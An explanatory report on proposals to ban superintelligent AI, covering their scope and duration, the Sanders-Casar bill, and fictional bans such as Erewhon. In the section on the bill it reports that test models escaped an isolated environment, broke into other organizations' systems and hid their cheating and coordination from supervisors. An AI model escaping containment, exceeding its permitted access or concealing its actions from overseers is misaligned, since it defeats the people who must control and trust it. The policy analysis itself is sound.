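# Giving Up Superhuman AI for Good: Permanent Bans, Their Enforcement, and What They Would Cost

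## What does it mean to give up advanced AI for good?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they plan to build it within the next decade, and a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want the law to stop them. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills that would do this in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Some supporters want the ban to last until superintelligence is shown to be safe. Others want it to be permanent, which would mean never building superintelligence, even once humanity is able to.

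Deciding not to develop a technology that one could develop is usually called relinquishment. The computer scientist Bill Joy popularized the term in 2000, in a magazine article about the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A society that tries to build a thinking machine and fails has not relinquished it, because it never had the ability to build one, and neither has a society that never had the idea. Superintelligence is an awkward case because people who give it up now are abandoning a line of research before they know for certain where it would have led.

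### How a halt ends

Halts on AI differ most obviously in how they end. A fixed-term moratorium ends on a stated date, whatever anyone has learned by then. A conditional ban lasts until stated conditions hold. A permanent ban has neither a date nor a condition for lifting it.

A clear example of a conditional ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. A bill announced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a permanent ban with a conditional one. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, the bill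 would ban superintelligent AI permanently but pause other advanced AI development only until a new federal regulator has set safety rules.

A pure fixed-term moratorium is hard to find. The usual example is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The letter's signatories wanted a pause of "at least 6 months" in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Six months was the minimum, and the pause had no fixed end date.

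Public debate often confuses a permanent ban on superhuman AI with a temporary pause or a ban on all AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported the 2025 statement under a headline about a "moratorium", though the statement has no end date. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the same statement a "Stop AI" letter, though it covers only superintelligence. Even people who know the subject well can be unclear about the terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate on pausing AI whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what they meant by "pause".

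The strictest of the three kinds may not draw the most objection. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, the policy writer Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet if the 2025 statement had simply been "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the clause about proving safety first because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Thezvi suspects that Ball misjudges how he would have reacted. Either way, the worry makes sense, because a condition needs a test and somebody with the authority to judge the result, and that judge might also have authority over current research.

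A conditional ban works exactly like a permanent one if nobody can ever meet its condition. A reader commenting under thezvi's post suspected that this was true of the statement, and asked whether any technology from fire to cellphones had ever met its two criteria. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums into those that authorities soon lifted, such as the voluntary 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans. A permanent ban can also turn out to be temporary. Even if an American statute bans something "permanently", the next Congress can repeal it with enough votes.

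Speed limits on AI development differ from relinquishment because the level of capability they allow keeps rising. As Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation on 30 November 2026 that might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He called an outright stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, has described limits on intelligence that rise as safety methods improve.

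### What a ban covers, where, and why

Two bans that end in the same way can forbid very different things. The narrowest forbids only superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute's statement defines as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This ban would leave nearly everything now on sale legal. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly, as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. That includes a machine as good as a competent person in many fields, so despite its title the bill also bans general AI. TechRadar points out that computers beat people at particular tasks decades ago, so under either definition a regulator would have to decide how much improvement, across how many tasks, is too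 much.

A ban can also target computing hardware. In March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centers only until Congress passes safeguards on AI. Outside fiction, hardly anyone has wanted a ban on all computing, which would also end uses such as payroll software and computer weather forecasts.

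Even a strictly enforced national ban can fail to prevent superintelligence, because it could still be built in another country. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) observed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to join, since a single defector could cancel the benefit. According to *Deconfusing pauses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main practical difference between slowing AI and halting it long-term is that individual governments can slow it with regulation and economic measures, whereas a long-term moratorium would need unprecedented international cooperation. Sanders and Casar propose both a domestic ban and an instruction to the US government to seek agreements abroad.

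People also want a ban for different reasons, and their reasons determine what could justify lifting it. Proof that the machines are safe could in principle satisfy someone who fears extinction, but not someone who fears that people would lose their purpose, because even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would do every job better than its owners. The signatories of the 2025 statement list human obsolescence, disempowerment and lost dignity alongside extinction. That may be why they set two conditions for lifting the ban: scientists must certify that the machines are safe, and the public must agree to live alongside them.

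A third possible reason is the welfare of the machines themselves. If software can suffer, building a lot of it could be a moral disaster even if every human benefits. The statement does not mention this reason, though Bostrom counts a future full of minds much less happy than they could have been as one way an advanced civilization can go badly wrong. A ban for this reason would depend mostly on whether a system feels anything and little on whether it is smarter than people, so it might permit some very capable machines and forbid some much less capable ones.

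### Four long-run futures

To describe the world that would follow if a permanent ban held, it helps to start with the usual classification of long-run futures. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) divides them into four types. In extinction, humanity dies out. In recurrent collapse, civilization repeatedly falls and rebuilds but stays within a fairly narrow range of development. In a plateau, civilization survives and its technology levels off, either near the present level or somewhat above it. In posthumanity, technology changes the basic conditions of human life, leading to very different cognitive abilities, population sizes, bodies, sensory experiences or life expectancies (EA Forum, *Long-term future*).

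That summary describes a plateau as a level beyond which no further advance is feasible. Bostrom's own category is wider, because he considered several reasons why technology might level off and found infeasibility the least convincing. The laws of physics seem to permit a posthuman condition. Difficulty alone would only delay it, as long as people can break the work into steps and manage them one at a time. Some technologies might run into barriers of complexity, but a plateau would require such barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI all at once. The remaining possibility is that humanity "decides" not to go on, which is the kind of plateau this section is about. That decision would have to interrupt a strong trend. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the preceding half century, the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100.

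A civilization can also stop advancing for good without choosing to. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom groups such cases under permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the feasible maximum. A collapse might destroy some resource that recovery depends on. Researchers might exhaust every approach that humans are capable of pursuing. Or a stable world regime might block further change, using surveillance and mood-altering drugs effective enough to make its overthrow impossible.

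From a distance, any of these could look like a chosen plateau, with the same tools in use generation after generation. A plateau is chosen only if people knew they had another option and turned it down. Tyranny is hard to classify, because a dictator who freezes technology makes the choice for everyone else. Bostrom's quotation marks around "decides" point to another difficult case, in which institutions and attitudes block development as a side effect, without anyone intending a halt. Even when one generation chooses freely and deliberately, its descendants inherit the plateau, and unless they can reopen the question, it is fair to ask in what sense they chose it.

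### An AI ban without a plateau

A ban on superintelligence is much narrower than a halt to technology. It would still allow better vaccines, new reactors and crewed flights to Mars. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute looks forward to AI tools that help solve pressing problems and asks only that companies stop short of superintelligence.

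Human enhancement could also continue, and some prominent supporters of a ban are counting on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's companion website, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* presents a halt as a way to buy time. Humanity would spend that time on biotechnology that makes people considerably smarter, until future researchers can cross safely from human intelligence to superintelligence. On this plan the halt is a stage on the way to superintelligence, and humanity "doesn't need to buy time forever".

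A civilization could therefore ban advanced AI without living on a plateau. Bostrom's posthuman condition requires only one of the radical changes on his list. He notes that a person who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old throughout life could expect to live about a thousand years. A civilization that ended ageing but never built a superintelligent machine might therefore count as posthuman by his definition.

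A ban on AI would not by itself bring technology in general to a plateau. One way that could happen is if further discoveries became too hard for human scientists. Bostrom mentions, as an objection to forecasts of runaway machine intelligence, that the easiest improvements come first and each later one takes more brainpower. If the same holds for physics and medicine, progress in a world limited to human minds might slow to a crawl even if no other research were banned. Enhancing human minds would delay the slowdown, perhaps for a long time.

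A permanent ban on superintelligence would eventually require stopping technological progress in general if what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture is true. The conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines where the piles rise first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring. Even neglected technologies eventually get built, because general progress makes them so easy that very little effort is enough. Bostrom allows that the conjecture may not be strictly true. A permanent AI ban that let other science continue would depend on superintelligence being an exception.

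A government that wants the ban to last forever also has a reason to restrict human enhancement, because people much cleverer than anyone alive today would be better at building forbidden machines. It would have to decide about uploading too, Bostrom's term for scanning a human brain and running the mind as software. An upload would start out as a human mind, but a computer could run it thousands of times faster than a brain and copy it in minutes, so allowing uploads would leave a large loophole in the ban. Each of these extensions needs a premise beyond the wish to avoid superintelligence, and someone who accepts the ban can reject that premise.

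### Nobody leaves, or nobody can

Calling a state permanent can mean that nobody ever leaves it or that nobody can. Suppose one village has an open road to the coast, but each generation stays for its own reasons, while a landslide has cut off another village. Centuries later their records might look identical, but only people in the first village could leave tomorrow.

A ban that lasts because people keep choosing it depends on everyone who will ever live under it. No treaty can guarantee their choices, and nobody can certify them in advance. If there is even a small fixed chance each year that people change their minds, someone will eventually abandon the ban. A ban that lasts whatever people want requires knowledge nobody can recover, factories nobody can rebuild, or institutions too strong to overturn. When institutions or values make a ban permanent in this way, it is called lock-in.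 Even lock-in has a limit, since the warming sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years.

Bostrom's definition of technological maturity makes a related distinction. A civilization can count as mature without having built superintelligence, provided it "could easily and quickly develop and deploy" the technology if it decided to. By that standard, an advanced society that keeps every other capability but chooses not to build superintelligence might already be mature. A society that has scrapped its chip factories and let the expertise die out probably would not be, even if its laws were identical.

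A permanent ban is hard to make secure without taking away later generations' choice. Destroying hardware, suppressing research and building institutions that no later majority can undo would secure the ban, but they would also turn a decision not to build advanced AI into an inability to build it. A ban that leaves the capability intact preserves the choice but depends on continued goodwill.

Bostrom put four questions to anyone who expects humanity to settle on a plateau by choice. How would enough unwillingness arise to stop a process that looks inevitable? How would the decision take effect everywhere, so that no country or underground movement carries on? What would keep it from being overturned for tens of thousands of years? And could all this happen without surveillance or mind control so powerful that it would itself transform the human condition? Other questions need answers too.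 Has anyone seriously proposed giving up advanced AI for good? What do fiction and the history of abandoned technologies suggest about its chances? Would success itself be an existential catastrophe, and could it still be better than building superintelligence or waiting?

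## Who has proposed it, and for how long?

People have argued for a quarter of a century that humanity should never build superhuman machines. Most made the case in essays and books, and several said little about how long the prohibition should last. The larger campaigns have mostly chosen wording that would allow superintelligence one day. A proposal for a permanent ban reached the United States Congress only in September 2026.

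### Essays and taboos

In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. A 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had convinced Joy that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility. He expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

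Joy worried most that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might all copy themselves. A single self-copying machine can become millions, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large plants, which governments can guard. Joy thought the new technologies might need little more than knowledge, so a small group could do the kind of damage that used to take a state.

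Joy concluded that people should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. This goes further than banning a product, because it also rules out the research that leads to it. He did not say exactly which research he meant. He gave no list of forbidden experiments and did not distinguish a dangerous robot from a useful one.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which came before the international treaty against them. He expected verification to be difficult but possible. Arms inspectors mostly visit military sites, but genetics and robotics are commercial fields, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside private companies. He thought this would require a great deal of openness about research, which he admitted would conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

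Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it. In 1995 the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the first atomic bombs, had asked scientists to stop all work on weapons of mass destruction, and Joy saw the code as an answer to that request. But an oath wouldn't stop the few people Joy feared, because they wouldn't take it seriously.

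Joy named no date or discovery that would end relinquishment. That makes it permanent by definition, though he doesn't seem to have considered its duration separately. He came closest in a remark about his own work on making software more reliable. He believed this work would make the world safer, and wrote that he would be obliged to stop if he ever came to believe the opposite. Kurzweil and the philosopher Max More wrote replies, mainly about whether people could defend themselves against dangerous technologies without developing them.

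In *We Need a Butlerian Jihad Against AI* (2021), the neuroscientist and novelist Erik Hoel called for a taboo, which is less formal than a treaty. The title comes from the war on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. Hoel doubted that estimates of extinction risk would ever persuade researchers to stop. He thought people should regard a machine with a humanlike mind as they regard a human-animal hybrid, as wrong to make even if it turned out to be harmless.

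Hoel's proposal is one of the most clearly permanent, because a taboo has no expiry date and, since it never depended on danger, no safety proof can lift it. His comparison also shows how a taboo can weaken. In the same year, biologists reported growing embryos containing both human and monkey cells for up to 20 days in a laboratory. They did not plan to bring any to term, so the taboo still held where people felt it most strongly, but it hadn't stopped the research leading up to it. A taboo on humanlike machines would face the same difficulty, since every step toward such a machine can be useful for something else.

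### Limits and impossibility

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a limit that regulators could measure. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he asked governments to set hard limits on the computation used to train or run a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI. Companies could build whatever they liked below those limits, and security features in the chips would help verify compliance.

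In a later essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he suggested limits of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The second limit matters because a developer can improve a trained system's results by giving it more computation while it runs.

Aguirre's limits have no end date, but they are not quite permanent, because they are numbers that a later government could raise without repudiating the whole policy. It might also have to lower them if researchers learned to do more with less computation. A limit of this kind could therefore remain in law for centuries while what it allowed changed every few years.

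Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supports a permanent ban on different grounds. He argued in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people can never control a superintelligence, however much engineering improves. To predict everything a much smarter system would do, people would have to be about as smart as it is. They couldn't fully check the system either, because the tool they used would need checking too. And a system that acts for decades, changing as it learns, would have to stay safe the whole time.

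Yampolskiy illustrates the problem of controlling AI with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally will stop even in the middle of a highway. A more sensible car waits until it reaches a safe place. A car that tries to work out what the passenger wants might guess that he needs a restroom and drive on to a rest stop. At the extreme, a car could ignore commands and take the passenger to a gym because exercise would do him good. As the car relies more on its own judgment, the passenger becomes safer from his own mistakes but has less say over where he goes. Yampolskiy thinks that no point along this range gives people both safety and control.

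If Yampolskiy is right, nobody will ever be able to prove that superhuman AI can be controlled. He can therefore support a ban that lasts until control is proven, as supporters of a temporary ban do, and still expect it to be permanent. He would allow narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

The argument is strong against anyone who wants a guarantee covering every possible system, but weaker against an engineer who wants to build one particular system that people can check. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine how every program will behave, yet they routinely prove useful facts about particular programs that they designed with proof in mind. No one knows whether a superintelligence could be designed that way. The car example also shows that people give up some control in return for better judgment, and many would think that worthwhile in a car.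 They might feel differently about a machine that ran the economy, especially if they couldn't reverse the decision.

### A moratorium to 2050

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, wants to prevent suffering in the machines themselves. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worried that, because software is easy to copy, one mistake could produce enormous numbers of suffering minds before anyone noticed.

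Metzinger thinks a being must meet four conditions to suffer. It must be conscious, it must have a model of itself so that the experience belongs to someone, and some of its states must feel bad. It must also be unable to recognize those states as products of its own mind, so that it experiences the badness as real. Researchers who could reliably rule out any one of these conditions would have grounds for a narrower ban.

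The 2050 end date is therefore only a default. Metzinger wanted research on these conditions to refine the moratorium over time, and the findings might justify ending it earlier or extending it. His proposal is still the closest thing in this debate to a fixed-term halt.

### Campaigns for a halt until it is safe

Organizations that campaign against superintelligence usually avoid the word "permanent". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, is the best known of those demanding a long halt. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. MIRI has since described a halt that might last "years, decades, or centuries".

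That range is so wide because MIRI ties the length of the halt to progress on safety, which nobody can schedule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts a treaty that would keep current, safe AI applications available and halt dangerous advances until development could go ahead without the risks it describes, including human extinction and war. The word "premature" in the title implies that there could be a right time to create superintelligence.

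People deciding whether to support such a treaty would reasonably want to know whether to expect it to last ten years or three hundred. A ten-year halt would delay some medical discoveries. Over three hundred years, about ten generations would live under it, and most of them would have had no part in the decision.

In *A Narrow Path* (2024), Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors proposed national laws and international institutions meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They expected humanity to use those years to build stable institutions and a proper science of AI, and then to develop more powerful systems under control.

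The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 has attracted far more signatures than any of these plans. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who did much to create modern AI. The statement calls for a ban that is "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Read strictly, this wording would let governments keep the ban even after both conditions were met, so signatories who want a permanent ban have no reason to object to it.

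The institute didn't specify what share of scientists makes a consensus, which scientists count, or what qualifies as strong public support. These definitions could easily change the length of the ban by decades.

Alongside the statement, the institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only about 5 percent favored fast, unregulated development. The survey is good evidence that Americans dislike the present course, but poor evidence about support for a permanent ban, because the 64 percent combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop forever. The institute also campaigns on the question, and respondents didn't have to weigh a ban against what they might lose by it, such as a cure for a relative's disease.

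### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They justified it partly by citing a series of accidents that summer. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI models being tested escaped an isolated environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

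To support the proposal, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or pause work if their technology advanced beyond their ability to keep it safe. Those promises were conditional halts too, but each company judged for itself whether the condition had been met, whereas Sanders and Casar would have the government decide.

Under the ban, no person or company in the United States may develop or deploy a superintelligence. The sponsors' summaries describe no procedure for a regulator to license one, even one that seemed safe.

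For other advanced AI, the bill combines a pause with a licensing system. The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After the pause, a company would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

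The threshold of 10^25 operations that Sanders and Casar want for a pause is not especially high. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much computation to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The European Union also uses 10^25 operations to decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. Aguirre's suggested training limit is a hundred times higher, though he meant it as a lasting ceiling. Sanders and Casar's pause would cover essentially every company trying to build a leading general-purpose model.

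The length of the pause could depend heavily on politics. Stan reports that it would end once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, and she mentions no deadline. A president who disliked the law could end the pause quickly by staffing the department with people who would write weak rules. Congress could refuse to fund the department and keep it from ever reaching full staff. The pause might then continue after the politicians who voted for it had left office, though the sponsors surely don't intend that.

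An individual who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces the company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

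Besides seeking agreements abroad, the United States would coordinate with allies and use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. Sanders compared the negotiations to the nuclear diplomacy of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), he recalled that even a committed conservative had sat down with a communist to negotiate. The precedent shows that rivals can reach an agreement, but it is discouraging for a permanent ban. The two leaders' 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and was meant to last indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019.

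The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times reported. Casar wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The Congress in which he introduced it ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

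### Could the ban already cover existing systems?

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their 3 September summary also included systems that match people. Their 23 September release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, limits the definition to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". A machine as good as a competent human at everything, but no better, may therefore be legal once the pause ends.

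A regulator would still have to decide which humans to use for comparison. Suppose it listed a hundred mental tasks, from translating a contract to planning a week's meals. Today's best AI systems would probably beat the average adult on a large share of them, because the average adult can't translate contracts, write software or recall a drug's side effects. The same systems would beat the best specialist in each field on far fewer. So whether an existing model counts as superintelligence could depend on which humans the regulator chose.

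The choice of tasks matters just as much. As Stan reports it, the test is whether a system beats people in most "domains or tasks", but there is no natural list of those. A system might count as superintelligent if half the list were school examinations, but fail if half were jobs that take several months and require dealing with difficult colleagues.

Under the September 23 release, a system also counts as superintelligent, whatever its general ability, if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The earlier summary also included "undermining" the government, a much lower threshold that a system good at propaganda might have met. No public evidence suggests that any existing system could overthrow a government, which is far harder than breaking into one company's computers. Proving that a system lacks the ability would be difficult,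 though, because nobody can test for it directly.

The part of the bill most likely to affect existing systems covers capabilities short of superintelligence. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which would be a milder rule than a ban.

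On the stricter reading, some current systems almost certainly qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and coordination from their supervisors. The sponsors claim that AI models can already create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. If that is true, existing products already have capabilities the sponsors want to outlaw.

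The consequences for a company depend on which label its system gets. A model with a precursor characteristic might survive if its makers could train the dangerous ability out of it, under the new department's supervision. That may be hard, because the knowledge that helps someone design a toxin is mostly ordinary chemistry. A model that met the definition of superintelligence would have to be destroyed, also under the department's supervision. In practice, its owner would have to delete every copy of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

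The act would therefore mainly stop developers from building new systems, but it could also require them to destroy existing ones. If the department compared machines with the average adult, it might have to order the destruction of products that millions of people use, although Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Comparing machines with the best specialists would avoid this, but it would let developers build much more capable systems before the ban applied. The definition would also change how companies advertise, because an executive's claim that a new model outperformed people at most mental work would be evidence in a case against the company.

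### The case against the bill

President Trump rejects the idea that superintelligence should be avoided. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that his administration would encourage it, "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. Roll Call quoted him saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States is well ahead of China and will stay there. He opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

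Trump also told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. If that usage spread, it would cause real trouble for the bill's supporters, since a ban on superintelligence would sound to many voters like a ban on all AI, including the software on their phones.

The objection about China is stronger than the argument over names. If a Chinese laboratory built superintelligence while the United States held back, Americans would still face any danger it posed, and a rival government might also have a decisive advantage over them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause for this reason.

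Supporters of a ban disagree about what a country would gain by building superintelligence first. Those who expect any superintelligence to escape its makers' control think China would lose control as surely as the United States would, and so would gain nothing by winning the race. Those who expect the makers to stay in control will be much more persuaded by the objection that a national ban would let China win. Views on a national ban therefore depend partly on whether people accept Yampolskiy's argument that superintelligence cannot be controlled.

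If Trump is right that the United States has a large lead, it could pause for a while and stay ahead. A one-year pause, for example, would shrink a two-year lead without ending it, but a permanent ban would eventually end any lead. The China objection therefore has limited force against the bill's temporary pause, if the pause is short, and much more against its permanent ban, unless an agreement follows. The bill calls for seeking an agreement, but the American halt would start at once and a treaty might take years.

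Other critics share the sponsors' fear but want a different remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable, verifiable agreement between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Representative Ro Khanna also wanted to start with an agreement with China, covering basic inspections and safety standards.

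Several employees of the companies that the bill would restrict support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that people shouldn't gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that a ban would be a good change "for the foreseeable future". Since the bill's ban would be permanent, his cautious wording suggests that some supporters want superintelligence stopped now but don't insist on banning it forever.

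### How many of the proposals are permanent?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040, whereas the Sanders-Casar act would ban it permanently. In 2035, the world might look much the same under either policy, with no superintelligence. The outcomes would differ in the 2040s. Researchers working toward a date have a reason to prepare for what follows it, for example by studying how to control such systems. Under a permanent ban, they would have less reason to do that work, and a government might be suspicious of them for doing it.

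| Proposal | Scope | Duration | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | No end stated | Nothing stated |
| Hoel, 2021 | Machines with humanlike minds | Permanent | Nothing, short of people losing the taboo |
| Metzinger, 2021 | Research that aims at or knowingly risks machine consciousness | To 2050 | The date, though research could bring it forward or push it back |
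| Aguirre, 2023 | Neural networks above a limit on computation | Indefinite | A decision to raise the limit |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | Superintelligence | Permanent | Proof of control, which he considers impossible |
| Miotti and co-authors, 2024 | Superintelligence | 20 years | Stable institutions and a mature science of AI |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Dangerous advances in AI | As long as needed | Development can proceed without the risks |
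| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Superintelligence | As long as needed | At least scientific consensus and strong public support |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Superintelligence | To 2040 | The date |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026: ban | Superintelligence | Permanent | Only a change in the law |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026: pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Temporary, with no reported deadline | A staffed department and clear rules |

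Among prominent proposals to stop superintelligence, plans with an end date or a condition only slightly outnumber permanent bans, although commentators often say that nearly everyone who wants to stop it wants a conditional ban. Hoel and Yampolskiy propose permanent bans, the main clause of the Sanders-Casar act is permanent, and Joy's relinquishment is permanent by default. Aguirre's limits fall in between. The count is weak evidence because these proposals are not a random sample, and adding one minor manifesto could change the balance.

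Until September 2026, proposals for a permanent ban came from individuals writing in their own names, while organizations that needed allies included a date or a condition in theirs. This wording can attract more signatories, because someone who never wants superintelligence and someone who wants it in fifty years can both sign a statement that says "not before it is safe", but only the first can sign one that says "never". Conditional wording therefore hides how many supporters would prefer a permanent ban, as it does in the Future of Life Institute's survey. A poll that offered "until it is safe" and "never" as separate answers, and reported them separately, would better measure support for a permanent ban.

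## How do fictional bans on thinking machines work, and how do they fail?

Novelists imagined bans on thinking machines about 150 years before a bill to impose one reached Congress. Each had to decide what would provoke the ban, what it would forbid, why people would go on obeying it and who would get around it. Anyone drafting a real law has to answer much the same questions, so the stories are useful as rough models.

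A story can show that a way of enforcing a ban is conceivable, and a good novelist will work out what people living under it would have to give up. The story can't show that the method would work, because the author decides whether it does, as Frank Herbert did when he made a ban last ten thousand years. Fictional failures are equally weak evidence that real bans would fail, since a ban that everyone obeys gives a novelist little plot.

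### Erewhon and the 271-year rule

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman raising sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper under the name "Cellarius". He suggested that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, and that by improving machines people were creating their own successors. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to feed and repair them, but he still called for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that if readers thought this was impossible, it proved their servitude had already begun.

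Nobody could carry out such a ban, and Butler was at least half joking. By 1872 he had a more workable version. In *Erewhon*, a traveler crosses a mountain range into a country that has abandoned its steam engines and railways. Its people live roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century and keep the wreckage of their old machines in museums.

A single book had persuaded them. Its author, a professor, began with the early earth, a hot and lifeless ball. An observer would have wrongly concluded that nothing conscious could ever come from it. He argued that machines, which have little consciousness now, could likewise gain more later. He added that machines had advanced further in a thousand years than animals had in millions. Some readers objected that machines can't breed. He replied that red clover can't breed without the bumblebee either, and that machines already make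 most other machines, with people in the role of the bee.

The professor feared how fast machines were improving and how much people depended on them. Steam power had let the population grow, so giving it up would cause great suffering, but he thought waiting would make things worse. He wanted to destroy machines that he admitted were harmless, because of what later machines might become. Modern proposals to limit the computation used in AI training rest on similar reasoning, since they would stop a system before anyone knows whether it would have done harm.

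The professor's case is weakest where he considers people who would be content to live as well-kept pets. He doesn't dispute that they would be better fed and probably happier, and says only that he shrinks in horror from the thought that anything could surpass his race. A reader who doesn't feel that horror has little reason to accept the ban. The Erewhonians preferred his argument to the one serious reply, which came from a writer who regarded machines as extra limbs. On that writer's view, a spade is a longer forearm, a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together, and destroying machines would be a kind of amputation.

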